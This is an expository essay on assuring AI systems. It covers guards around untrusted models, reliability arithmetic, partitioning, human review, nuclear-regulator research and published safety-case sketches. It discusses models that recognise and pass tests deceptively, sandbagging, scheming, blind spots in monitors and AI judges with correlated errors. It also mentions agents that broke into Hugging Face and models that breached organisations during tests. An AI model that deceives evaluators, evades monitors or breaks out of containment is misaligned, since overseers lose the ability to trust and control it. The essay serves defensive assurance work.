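So current models can often recognise tests, but few have been shown to exploit this. That doesn't justify setting d at 83%, but a company can't assume d is near zero either. Tests like Anthropic's, which suppress the signs of awareness, should keep more of their weight as evidence because a deceptive model is less likely to pass them.

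### Is it reasonable to assume the worst?

Calling a model malicious, or an insider, attributes an intention to it that nobody has established. Bloomfield and Rushby are wary even of the word "trustworthy", which they find somewhat anthropomorphic, and prefer neutral engineering terms. But the argument doesn't depend on intention. *The Evaluation Differential* claims only that models' behaviour depends on the context in which it is measured, not that models are aware in any "philosophically loaded sense". The calculations above also used only the probability of passing. An assurance case could include the claim that the model might produce any output its permissions allow, whatever its test record. This is close to the Byzantine reading and avoids a dispute about whether software can have malice.

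A more practical worry is that nothing could be assured on such an assumption. Avižienis and colleagues count an unjustifiably high requirement as a fault in the specification. Their example is a planned American air traffic control system, which was at first allowed only three seconds of complete outage a year. The 1994 contract relaxed this to five minutes.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that a system can have strong assurance even if its case assumes very little about the AI inside it. In the hospital example, if the hospital stops trusting the model, it can no longer multiply the two error rates to reach its limit of one dangerous dose in 100,000. But the program's range is wrong for at most one dose in 1,000, so at most one dose in 1,000 can be dangerous and still reach a list. This limit is a hundred times weaker, but it holds however the model behaves, provided that the model can't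 alter or bypass the program. To restore the original limit, the hospital would have to make the program a hundred times more reliable.

For an assistant that gives personal advice, there is nothing like a dosing table to check the advice against. The worst-case assumption then gives no useful limit, and the objection is correct. The developer needs separate evidence that the model isn't deceptive or that it can't do the relevant harm. Without either, the developer should conclude that the system has not been assured, which is more useful to know than a figure based on tests that a deceptive model would pass.

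The money may be better spent on addressing ordinary mistakes, which Bloomfield and Rushby already treat as a major cause of failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the alignment risk of the company's more capable Claude Fable 5 as very low, and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. These are a developer's judgements about its own products, and they rest partly on the kind of evaluation whose value is in doubt. Still, the hospital has already found one ordinary cause of dangerous doses and has no sign that its model is deceptive.

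The two concerns compete less than they seem to, because a check that stops any out-of-range dose works whether the model was deceptive or merely wrong. The extra work is in making that check reliable enough to be the only safeguard. The hospital was right to fix the kidney results first, since its model can only propose doses. A company whose agents can change its servers has less reason to wait before addressing possible deception, because one agent can do serious damage and its copies may do the same.

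## Can a general-purpose model be assured, or only the system that contains it?

The hospital could limit dangerous doses without trusting its model because it could check each dose against a dosing table. If it now gives staff a chat window to the same model for letters, rotas, literature searches and anything else they think of, the hospital no longer knows what it should check.

Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can give strong assurance for a general-purpose model by itself. Their argument runs through several papers and comes to this:

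1. A system's hazards depend on where and how people use it.
2. Strong assurance of a component requires an understanding of how it works.
3. Nobody understands learned models that well.
4. So assurance has to be about a system with a defined purpose, and the case for that system should take little or no credit for the model.

A case takes credit for a component when confidence in the top claim depends on that component working properly. The hospital took credit for its model when it relied on the model getting 99 drafts in 100 right, but not when it relied on the program alone.

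### Do hazards depend on use?

American regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software by itself, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. The regulators examine an autopilot's software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. A command to pitch down can be harmless at high altitude and fatal near the ground, and nothing in the code distinguishes the two.

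Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps:

1. describe the environment
2. state what the system should do
3. look for hazards
4. set safety requirements
5. check that the requirements deal with all the hazards
6. specify how the system will work
7. build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements
8. write an assurance case for the whole

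The developer of a general-purpose model has trouble with every step up to the check on the requirements, because it doesn't know where the model will be used. Those steps fall to whoever builds a product on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby trace failures in aviation to the same steps, where the requirements didn't cover the hazards. They know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure of verification.

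The engine is an awkward example for them because it is a component that gets its own certificate. Presumably this works because an engine does one job, and its maker can specify the loads, temperatures and altitudes it must withstand. So it seems possible to assure a component separately if its uses are narrow enough to specify, which a general-purpose model's uses are not.

Some hazards hardly depend on the product. A model that can explain how to make a biological weapon can probably do so in both a hospital's chat window and a homework app. In their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby accept that harm can come from what a system is able to do, without any failure. Although the harm still happens out in the world, the developer can analyse this hazard once for every product, and is much better placed to do so than a hospital.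 If the developer could show that the model lacked the ability, that result would also hold in every product. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns a case of this kind, about whether a model is able to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes. But showing that a model can't help anyone build a weapon doesn't rule out other harms, such as getting a dose wrong.

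Another reason to examine the model itself is that a single model serves so many systems. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 companies each use it for 10,000 conversations a year, and one conversation in a million leads to serious harm. A typical company would see one case a century, while the model would be involved in 1,000 cases a year. No company would notice the pattern from its own records. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale.

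They would divide the work of assurance between a model's developers and the people who build on it. They ask which general claims about the model would be most useful to those builders, and they want developers to give the builders access to the assurance evidence and a way to add their own checks. They compare the general quality of software to the quality of the metal in an aircraft part. Everyone expects good metal, but it isn't enough to show that the aircraft is safe. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, likewise starts from the ways nuclear operators might apply AI.

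This answer is sensible, since most hazards depend on how the model is used. But it still requires claims about the model itself for the remaining hazards, and only the developer has the access needed to support those claims.

### How much understanding does assurance need?

The second premise is only about strong assurance. Testing alone was enough to support the hospital's claim that its model is right 99 times in 100, without anyone understanding the weights. Lack of understanding limits how much credit a case can take for a model, but the case can still take some unless the model might be deceptive.

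Bloomfield and Rushby don't think a developer can close the gap between everyday and critical systems by trying harder with the same methods. A model that passes ten times as many tests as its predecessor is still built with everyday engineering methods.

Airlines trust pilots, though nobody understands a pilot's brain the way engineers understand an autopilot, partly because they don't rely on one pilot being right every time. There is also a second pilot, instruments, alarms and air traffic control. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat an AI component in roughly the same way. People also have long experience of how pilots fail. A pilot who qualifies this year will probably make the same kinds of mistake as one who qualified ten years ago, but a new model may make mistakes that the last one never did.

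### Could the model itself become assurable?

The third premise describes current conditions, which several research programmes aim to change. One of them, "guaranteed safe" AI, would combine a formal safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier that checks the AI's behaviour against both. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds related work under the name Safeguarded AI.

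In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby consider the proposal speculative and complain that it covers only three of the eight steps: the description of the environment, the safety requirements and the verification. It omits the search for hazards, the check on the requirements and the assurance case, which they consider the hardest parts and the most prone to failure. They allow that the missing steps may be implicit, and nothing seems to prevent the proposal's supporters from adding them.

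The need for a model of the world looks like a bigger obstacle for general-purpose AI. Engineers have equations for the pressure in a chemical reactor, but verifying the hospital's chat window in the same way would require equations for how a patient reacts to a badly worded letter. Where such a model exists, the verifier could check each action as the system runs. The AI would then remain untrusted, and the proposal would be close to what Bloomfield and Rushby already recommend.

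Interpretability research might one day let engineers explain how a general-purpose model works, which they can't do now because the model is learned. This wouldn't defeat the whole argument, because they also can't list the hazards of a model that is general. A small network that reads speed limit signs has only the first problem. Even if researchers could read a large model's weights as easily as code, they wouldn't know whether the hospital's staff would ask it about rotas or about morphine.

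Bloomfield and Rushby are harsher about alignment research, which tries to make a model behave as its developers intend. They end the October 2025 position paper by urging everyone to "stop trying to align AI models", and they call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem. They argue that further training can suppress many bad answers but will miss some, because a language model has a huge number of defects, each of them rare.

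That is a good reason to doubt that alignment can provide strong assurance with today's methods. It doesn't establish that the problem is intractable, which is a prediction about research, or justify stopping work on it. The same paper calls internal tuning to reduce false statements "welcome and necessary", though insufficient. The hospital example shows why it is necessary. If the model drafted dangerous doses half the time instead of once in 100, and the program still missed one error in 1,000, a dangerous dose would reach a list once in every 2,000 drafts, fifty times the hospital's limit. Staff would also have to deal with the blocked half of the drafts. A check that seldom has to act is easier to design, and people are more likely to leave it switched on.

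### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Even if all three premises are true, they imply only that nobody can strongly assure the model, not that anybody can strongly assure the system around it. To support the conclusion, an author using Assurance 2.0 would have to add a side-claim that something outside the model can prevent the harm and that engineers understand that safeguard well enough to assure it. The hospital's dosing program satisfies this side-claim, but nothing in the chat window does.

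Bloomfield and Rushby describe two perspectives on this difficulty. From a dependability perspective, engineers try to minimise the trust they place in AI, mainly by surrounding it with simpler components that check or limit it. From a trustworthiness perspective, they try to justify trust in the AI itself. The two perspectives form a spectrum, because some checks need AI as well. A device that stops a self-driving car from hitting a cyclist has to recognise the cyclist, and conventional software is bad at that. Engineers then have to justify some trust in the AI that does the checking.

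The contrast between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI" comes from *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, by Winther and Fredriksen (2025) of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology. They think the demand for safe AI can be self-defeating, because the ways of meeting it give up some of the benefit that made AI attractive. Developers may have to choose a simpler technique, restrict what the AI learns, or reject any output that their rules don't recognise as acceptable, even when that output is better than a conventional controller's.

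They illustrate the alternative with a car that has adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane assistance and collision avoidance. They count only the last two as safety functions. Designers could build lane assistance around a cable in the road, and collision avoidance around radar and simple rules. AI could then run the cruise control and make the ride smoother. If the AI behaved strangely, the collision system would step in and the passengers would have an annoying journey. Winther and Fredriksen call this a reliability problem instead of a safety problem, and reliability problems need much less assurance.

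The same reasoning applies to a plant that already has an independent emergency shutdown. Its owners can add AI to the ordinary controls if they can show that nothing they add interferes with the shutdown. The AI can even keep learning, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how it works.

The example is convincing partly because Winther and Fredriksen chose functions that conventional technology can handle, and they admit to simplifying. Burying a cable in every road would also be expensive. More importantly, they consider only AI that controls physical equipment, and exclude the interaction between AI and people. Bloomfield and Rushby applied the distinction to language models. A plant's instruments measure temperature and pressure, which often change slowly enough to leave time to intervene, whereas a chatbot affects the world through the people who read its answers, and no instrument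 measures what they come to believe.

### From perception to a bare model with tools

In the October 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby arrange systems by how much of each one is AI. The table follows their order.

| System | What surrounds the AI | What an assurance case can use |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car, where AI may do little more than perceive | A great deal of conventional engineering | External checks, some of which may need AI |
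| System built for one purpose, such as logistics | An architecture designed around known hazards | Required failure rates worked out from those hazards, and external checks |
| Product that is mostly a general language model | A thin wrapper | External checks, which probably need more AI |
| General model with prompts and perhaps tools | Almost nothing | Little, because people can't easily define a correct result |

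Assuring the logistics system depends mostly on its having a specific purpose. Its engineers can ask what happens if a lorry of insulin arrives a day late, estimate how often that would be tolerable, and design the checks accordingly, without needing to know whether the AI is trustworthy in general.

When a system is just a thin wrapper around a model, people often expect the developer to build the protections into the model. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They argue that everything a language model writes is a hallucination, in the sense that it generates text instead of looking it up, and that training only makes the harmful and useless ones rarer. So they insist on checks outside the model. Conventional software can sometimes do the checking. For example, a program can verify that a rota gives every nurse enough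 rest even if it couldn't have written the rota. To check for bias, a bank could run several copies of its model on the same loan application with small changes, such as a different address, and compare the answers.

By the last row, the side-claim has mostly failed. Bloomfield and Rushby say that these systems can take on basically any task a person does at a computer, and that users judge the results by "I know it when I see it". The argument still gives a reason not to trust the model, but no longer identifies a system to trust instead. A developer could fairly reply that if nothing surrounds the model, any protection must come from the model, so work on its trustworthiness matters most here. Bloomfield and Rushby would answer that somebody should build the surrounding system. Both can be right, because an imperfectly trained model is better than an untrained one, but neither model has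 strong assurance.

The argument also applies to a developer that uses its own model internally, even though no separate company defines a purpose and builds a system. The model still runs on particular servers, with particular permissions and network connections. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the arrangements that failed to isolate them were part of the containing system. The developer therefore has to do the work of both companies, without a customer that has its own reasons to ask awkward questions.

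In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby complained that none of the company or government frameworks they had examined mentioned diversity, strongly assured checks or layers of defence. Some official advice has since moved closer to their position. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of agents, among them least privilege, runtime assurance and interruptibility. A company can apply these three even if no one yet understands the model.

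### Four questions about the chat window

Bloomfield and Rushby organise *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* around four questions, which the hospital can use to start assuring its chat window.

The system includes the staff, what they do with the answers, and the supplier who sends out new versions. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the CrowdStrike crash, when a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world. A bad update could disable the chat window on every ward at once, so the hospital has to consider what happens if staff have come to depend on it.

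The hospital can't work out how good the model has to be for every possible use. Nuclear engineers can't consider every possible event either, so they design for the worst credible ones, such as the largest tsunami that could plausibly reach the site. The commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit look like an attempt to do the same for catastrophic misuse, but Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody explained how those cases were chosen, and they doubt that a list of worst cases for AI could be complete. They suggest also analysing representative applications. The hospital might look for hazards in writing letters to family doctors, summarising research and answering questions about doses.

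*What is the impact of criticality on development?* A wrong answer about morphine could kill someone, while a clumsy letter is only a nuisance. More effort with everyday methods won't make the chat window good enough for morphine, so the hospital should send questions about doses to the system that has the dosing program. Probably the best practical reply to the claim that general-purpose AI can't be assured is that an organisation can often divide a general use into several specific ones and refuse the rest. It loses some convenience, and staff may still ask about doses in words the filter doesn't recognise.

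How much we should trust a system depends on the decision as well as on the system. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much harm a bad decision would do before anyone detected it, and whether the people responsible could recover. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs much more confidence than the hospital, which can switch off its chat window tomorrow, because the developer can't get the weights back or control what systems people build around them.

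### Does the argument depend on AGI being remote?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In the October 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby say it requires "real intelligence" and that current technology is a long way from this. They want policymakers to concentrate on "Artificial Fairly General (or Fairly Good) Intelligence" (AFGI), their term for systems only a little more powerful than those of 2025. The harms that concern them include unemployment caused by systems that are just good enough, worse work where the systems prove inadequate, and growing mistrust of institutions. They consider regulators' attention to speculative existential risks a distraction that amounts to "regulatory capture".

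These are opinions, and Bloomfield and Rushby are more cautious in their longer report on AI, where they concede that AGI in the near term is possible. Measurements since October 2025 give more reason for that caution. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its January 2026 table put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three and a half hours. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer than that, and a correction in March had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to a fifth. Succeeding half the time on test tasks isn't general intelligence, but policymakers now have to deal with systems that are more than "only a little more powerful" than those of 2025.

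The case against assuring a model by itself has no premise about AGI, so it would be just as strong if AGI arrived next year. The advice about priorities does depend on how soon AGI arrives. The hope of assuring the surrounding system also depends on this to some extent, because a more capable model may find ways round the system's checks. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that humanity owes its power more to cooperation, society and culture than to intelligence, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also cooperating.

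## How can a dependable system be built around an untrusted model?

The hospital's dosing program is a guard, a separate component that checks or limits what another component does while the system runs. Engineers used guards long before machine learning, for example around bought-in software whose development they couldn't inspect. Engineers can also confine an unreliable component to one part of the system, narrow the conditions it works in, add further layers of protection, or have a person review its output. All these methods depend on knowing something about the task, so they work much better for doses than for free text.

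### What a guard has to know

A guard needs a model of the current situation and a model of how that part of the world works, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the local model and the domain model. The hospital program's local model comes from the patient's weight and kidney results, and its domain model comes from the dosing table. Neither comes from an AI, so engineers can examine both by ordinary methods. The same is true of a guard that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside a block of airspace. Conventional navigation locates the aircraft, and conventional guidance can take over if the AI steers it out.

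A self-driving car's guard may need AI to recognise people on the road. A simple system that brakes for any obstacle ahead would avoid this need, but it would brake hard even for a cardboard box. It would also prevent only some of the 5.9 million accidents that a study cited by Bloomfield and Rushby sorted into 37 categories.

A guard also should not rely on the same information as the component it checks. If the car's perception misses a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same perception will approve the car's path. The hospital made this mistake with its kidney results, and could make it again by letting doctors dictate their notes. OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper sometimes adds phrases that nobody spoke, which can produce wrong drug lists in medical records. The program would not catch such an error if it relied on the same transcript as the model.

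A guard that checks free text can block a forbidden phrase, but it would need information about what a patient already believes to determine whether a letter will mislead them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of someone asking a model to rewrite a passage. The request is the same whether the model is helping a non-native speaker or hiding plagiarism, so the guard may be unable to distinguish the two.

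An agent's actions are easier to check because a guard can compare each command with a list of permissions. But a series of permitted commands can still do harm. Adelard points out that if nobody can say which sequences of actions are safe, a monitor can react only after the system has entered an unsafe state.

### What a blind spot does to the arithmetic

The hospital's limit assumes that the model drafts a harmful dose once in 100 demands, that the program misses one error in 1,000, and that the two are independent:

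1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

Now suppose the program is blind to 5% of the model's errors and misses one in 1,000 of the rest. This is a realistic figure, because the program passed one of the 20 bad drafts before the hospital changed its source of kidney results. The rate becomes:

1/100 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 1/2,000

The last column of this table shows what the hospital would gain by making the program a thousand times better at catching the errors it can see:

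| Share of the model's errors the program can't see | Harmful doses, if it misses 1 in 1,000 of the others | Harmful doses, if it misses 1 in a million of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 50,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 9,100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

With a 5% blind spot, the improvement makes almost no difference. The hospital should spend its money on finding the blind spot.

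Showing that there is no blind spot is much harder. To be 95% confident that the program misses at most one in 1,000 of the model's own errors, the hospital would have to run about 3,000 of those errors through it without a miss. If the model errs once in 100 drafts, it would take about 300,000 drafts to produce that many errors, and pharmacists would have to check every draft. Testing the whole system directly would require them to check the same number of doses. Bloomfield and Rushby accordingly treat validating independence as a variant of the problem with testing. Planted errors take less work, but they reveal only the kinds of blind spot that somebody thought to test for.

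### Pairing an unreliable channel with one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. Their system has two channels, either of which can keep it safe. Channel A is unreliable and fails on a proportion p_A of demands. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. They use p_B for the probability that B is not perfect, rather than for its failure rate.

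The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

Multiplying two channels' failure rates is risky because a difficult demand may cause both to fail. But whether B is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If p_A is known, learning that B has a flaw doesn't change the chance that A will fail on a randomly chosen demand, so p_A can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. The product is an upper limit on the chance that both channels fail, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

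If A fails once in 100 demands and an assessor is 99.9% sure that B is perfect, the limit is one in 100,000. If the assessor is only 95% sure, the limit is one in 2,000, about the same as with the 5% blind spot.

In practice, assessors don't know p_A or p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. A mistake in the hospital's definition of a safe dose could make both channels fail. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a third number for the probability of such a shared mistake. If the hospital thinks there is one chance in 10,000 of a mistake that would make both channels fail on every demand, it can't claim a limit below one in 10,000, however good the channels are.

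Few guards qualify as possibly perfect. The hospital has a proof for the code that compares a dose with a range, so that code is a candidate. The program as a whole isn't, because the audit found two wrong ranges in 10,000. A guard based on AI doesn't qualify if its developers know that it makes mistakes. Its p_B is then 1, and the limit is p_A, as if there were no guard. The guard may well stop most errors, but the hospital would need another argument to count that benefit when claiming the system is safe.

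### Confining the model

Partitioning separates the critical parts of a system from everything else, so that a fault can't spread and the parts that need the strongest assurance stay small. In the hospital, partitioning stops the model from editing the dosing table, switching off the program or printing a list. To justify relying on this separation, engineers must know every route between the parts. Bloomfield and Rushby would allow only well-tried partitioning mechanisms.

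Partitioning is especially useful for agents because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether an output is right. But it controls only where an output goes. A chatbot with no connection to other systems can still give a nurse bad advice, and the nurse can act on it. Adelard makes a similar point about AI that only analyses a nuclear plant's logs. The AI can't shut the plant down, but an operator reads its conclusions and may act on them.

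Barriers of this kind also fail. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed the breaches that July. Misconfigured evaluations had let test activity reach real organisations. The three breaches are good evidence that an outer barrier has faults of its own, though they don't give a failure rate. A case that relies on such a barrier needs a side-claim that the barrier in operation is the one the engineers designed, and somebody has to keep checking that claim.

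Engineers can also limit the conditions in which a system operates, called its operational design domain, so a self-driving system might work only on motorways. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the domain further and giving each part its own simple backup guard, such as radar with emergency braking for heavy traffic and cameras with speed control for open highways. A detector would choose the right guard, so the detector would need strong assurance too.

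A narrow domain also removes hazards unrelated to the job. A product that gives medical advice doesn't need to send its language model requests about how to make chemical weapons, so its designers can make such requests impossible.

The hospital can easily restrict its system to adults because it has every patient's age on record, but keeping questions about morphine out of the chat window is harder. Even for images, it can be difficult to check whether an input falls within the approved conditions. Adelard considers a system approved only for certain lighting, and suggests that the practical solution may be to install more lamps. There is no equivalent for language, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on current methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

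### Outputs that something else can check

An untrusted model can be useful for work that is hard to do but easy to check. For example, a language model can translate a requirement written in English into a formal version that a verification tool can analyse. The tool either accepts the formal version or returns an error for the model to correct, so it doesn't matter how the model arrived at the version that passes. Adelard makes the same argument about design, where an AI that usually fails is still useful if engineers can recognise its one good design.

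The check must cover everything that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that an AI might propose an aircraft with a different shape on each side, which could defeat the simulator meant to test it. A formal requirement can also pass every test and still differ from what the engineer meant. Engineers can rehearse an agent's plan on a digital twin, a computer model of the real plant, but the rehearsal is less reliable where the twin differs from the plant.

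When a model's output is free text, a developer can ask the model to give its reasons in a form that a program can check. The program can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but somebody still has to check whether the premises are true, and few patients could do that for a medical diagnosis. This method therefore works better for the parts of an answer that can be looked up, such as a dose or a citation, than for the advice around them.

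### Layers of protection, some of them AI

Nuclear plants usually have several layers of protection. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if a safety limit is crossed. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance. The other two make emergency shutdowns less frequent, which matters because they are disruptive and expensive.

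Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar arrangement for AI, with a second AI system between the main one and a conventional backup. The second system should differ from the first in design and training. It needs only modest assurance, because it supports the claim that the backup will seldom have to act.

Suppose the hospital adds another language model that catches nine in ten bad drafts and has them corrected. The program then has to block one draft in 1,000 instead of one in 100, and pharmacists are interrupted a tenth as often. But the hospital can't claim that harm to patients also falls to a tenth, because the errors that both models overlook may be the same ones that the program misses.

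Free text often has no conventional backup, so the AI guard is the last layer, and it matters much more whether the guard and the model it checks make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different designs and came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

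The attack on Hugging Face is cruder evidence that copies of one model can fail together. The hospital would need to know the share of one model's harmful errors that a particular guard misses, and none of these results measures that. Spotting another model's mistake is also a different task from answering a question, and a guard can be given instructions about what to look for. But the results are reason enough not to multiply the error rates of two language models.

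Guardrails trained into the model are weaker still, because they depend on the same understanding of the conversation as the answer they are supposed to check. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that, as models improve, companies will come to trust these guardrails and cut back on external checks.

### The pharmacist as a guard

A human reviewer can notice things that aren't in the patient's file, but people are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automatic system's output without enough scrutiny. Adelard lists several causes. Users may assume that the system works equally well on every kind of input or has considered everything they know, and they may doubt their own ability at a complicated task. Good results on easy cases can also lead them to trust the system too much on hard ones. The opposite problem occurs when a system raises so many false alarms that users start to ignore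 it.

The rarity of errors makes this worse. Suppose a pharmacist spends a minute rereading each dose that the program has passed, and one in 100,000 is harmful. She would come across a harmful dose about once in 1,700 hours, or roughly once in a working year. Hardly anyone could stay alert for that long. Her time would be better spent on the doses the program has blocked, where errors are common. Planted errors could show whether her attention is slipping.

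A reviewer may also have too much to review. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of military intelligence systems that identify 100 potential targets a day, where people used to identify 50 a year. Military doctrine requires a person to approve each target, but at that rate the approval can mean very little.

Even an attentive expert can misunderstand a situation from the start. In 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke filled the cabin. On earlier versions of the aircraft, the cabin's air came from the right engine, so the pilots blamed that engine and shut it down, although several instruments indicated a problem with the left one. The left engine then failed, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth, killing 47 people. A fluent but mistaken explanation from a language model could reinforce this kind of misunderstanding.

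Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) therefore separates failures that are obvious to a person or a conventional monitor from those that are plausible but wrong. Plausible failures may go unnoticed until they affect other equipment, so an assurance case can't rely on the operator to step in. Human review works best when the reviewer has separate information and could have done the task without the AI. The pharmacist meets both conditions when checking a dose if she has the laboratory's results, whereas a nurse who asks the chat window to summarise fifty papers she hasn't read meets neither.

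### After a failure

To recover from a failure, people have to detect it in time and know of a safe state to put the system in. If the hospital's model misbehaves, the safe state is for pharmacists to write the lists themselves. Adelard expects most AI systems to hand over to a person, because if conventional software could do the job, nobody would have needed the AI. The hospital therefore needs enough available pharmacists who have kept up the skill. There is no such safe state once a patient has read a letter or an agent has sent a message to an outside company.

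The hospital can often get a warning before anyone is harmed by tracking a measurement that engineers call a safety performance indicator. For a self-driving car, this might be how often the car comes within a metre of a pedestrian, and for the hospital it could be the share of drafts that the program blocks. If that share rises from one in 100 to three in 100 after an update, the model no longer meets the claim the hospital made about it, and more harmful doses are probably getting through.

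How much engineers can learn from failures depends on how many different faults there are. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from Koopman in which two systems each fail once in a million demands. The first has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million demands. The second has 100,000, each causing a failure once in 100 billion. After a billion demands, the first system's engineers will have seen essentially all its faults and can fix them. The second system's engineers will have seen about 1%, so fixing all of those would reduce the failure rate by only 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to resemble the second system. If they are right, a developer could fix the fault behind every incident users report and still barely reduce the rate of serious failures.

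### Research for the nuclear regulator

Both of Adelard's reports for ONR are about the "AI-modulated system", meaning all the people and technology in a system whose behaviour an AI component influences. Adelard avoids the more common term "AI-enabled" because it presupposes that the AI is an improvement. The model of such a system includes the running AI, its monitors, the operators and the plant, as well as the training data and the people who choose that data.

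The owner of a plant could justify using AI with any of three claims. The plant might tolerate whatever the AI does, for example because a valve physically can't open too far. Other components or people might prevent the AI's failures from causing harm. Or the AI might remove a greater risk than it adds, as when a robot spares a worker from radiation. Adelard points out that, in the first case, a random number generator would be just as safe behind the same valve, so the owner still has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional alternative.

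Monitors can watch the AI's inputs, its internal state or its outputs. Adelard is sceptical about monitoring internal state, and warns against treating a model's own confidence score as a probability. When monitoring outputs, tighter limits on what the AI may do are easier to enforce, but they reduce the benefit of having the AI.

The *Route Map* rates the risk of AI that only informs or advises as low, AI with limited control as medium and fully autonomous AI as high, though it notes that bad advice about a critical operation could still be very dangerous. For any system that affects safety, the rating rises if failures are hard to detect. Adelard recommends that the industry try its assurance methods on systems with limited control before attempting full autonomy. Language model agents with wide permissions belong in the fully autonomous category.

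These conclusions are close to those of Bloomfield and Rushby but don't independently support them, because Bloomfield works at Adelard and co-wrote the 2021 report that this research continues. The work is also at an early stage. Adelard lists eleven topics for further research, including four questions that anyone who wants to assure an open-ended agent will need to answer: how to monitor autonomous systems, how operators can detect an AI's errors, what should count as an explanation, and what could make up for the limits of testing.

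## How do published frontier AI safety case sketches compare?

A nuclear operator can sometimes argue that its plant will stay safe whatever an AI component does. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such surrounding system to rely on, so many of the safety case sketches that researchers have published since 2024 make claims about the model itself. One deals with a model that might help hackers, another with a model that might pursue hidden aims, and a third with an AI research agent trained to be honest. None of these three is a completed case for a real deployment.

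### The cyber inability template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, even without safeguards. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They put no figure on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet measure such a risk reliably and a number would suggest more rigour than there is.

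They divide attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the argument continues in four steps:

1. The developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical training but little knowledge of security finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. It chooses proxy tasks to stand in for the real attack. Here they are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden string of text.
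3. It sets a threshold by finding out how people perform on the same tasks. The model must not raise the non-expert to the level of someone with one to three years in the profession.
4. It runs the tests and argues that they brought out the model's full ability.

The evidence is therefore mostly test results, supported by expert opinion and outside reviews. Goemans and colleagues raise many doubts about it. Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models may have gaps. A hostile state might train the model further on data that the testers don't have. The model might also be sandbagging, although in 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Models can now often recognise a test, so developers can't simply repeat that judgement.

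The template also assumes that a model too weak to help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That assumption is less safe for language models than for people, because a model might fail to guide a novice through an attack and still save an expert a month's work. Goemans and colleagues recognise part of the problem and want later work to cover attacks that become larger or more frequent without the attacker becoming more skilled.

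### The scheming sketch

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider a model that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The top claim is that the model is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome in this way at any point in its life. They break the probability into three parts:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

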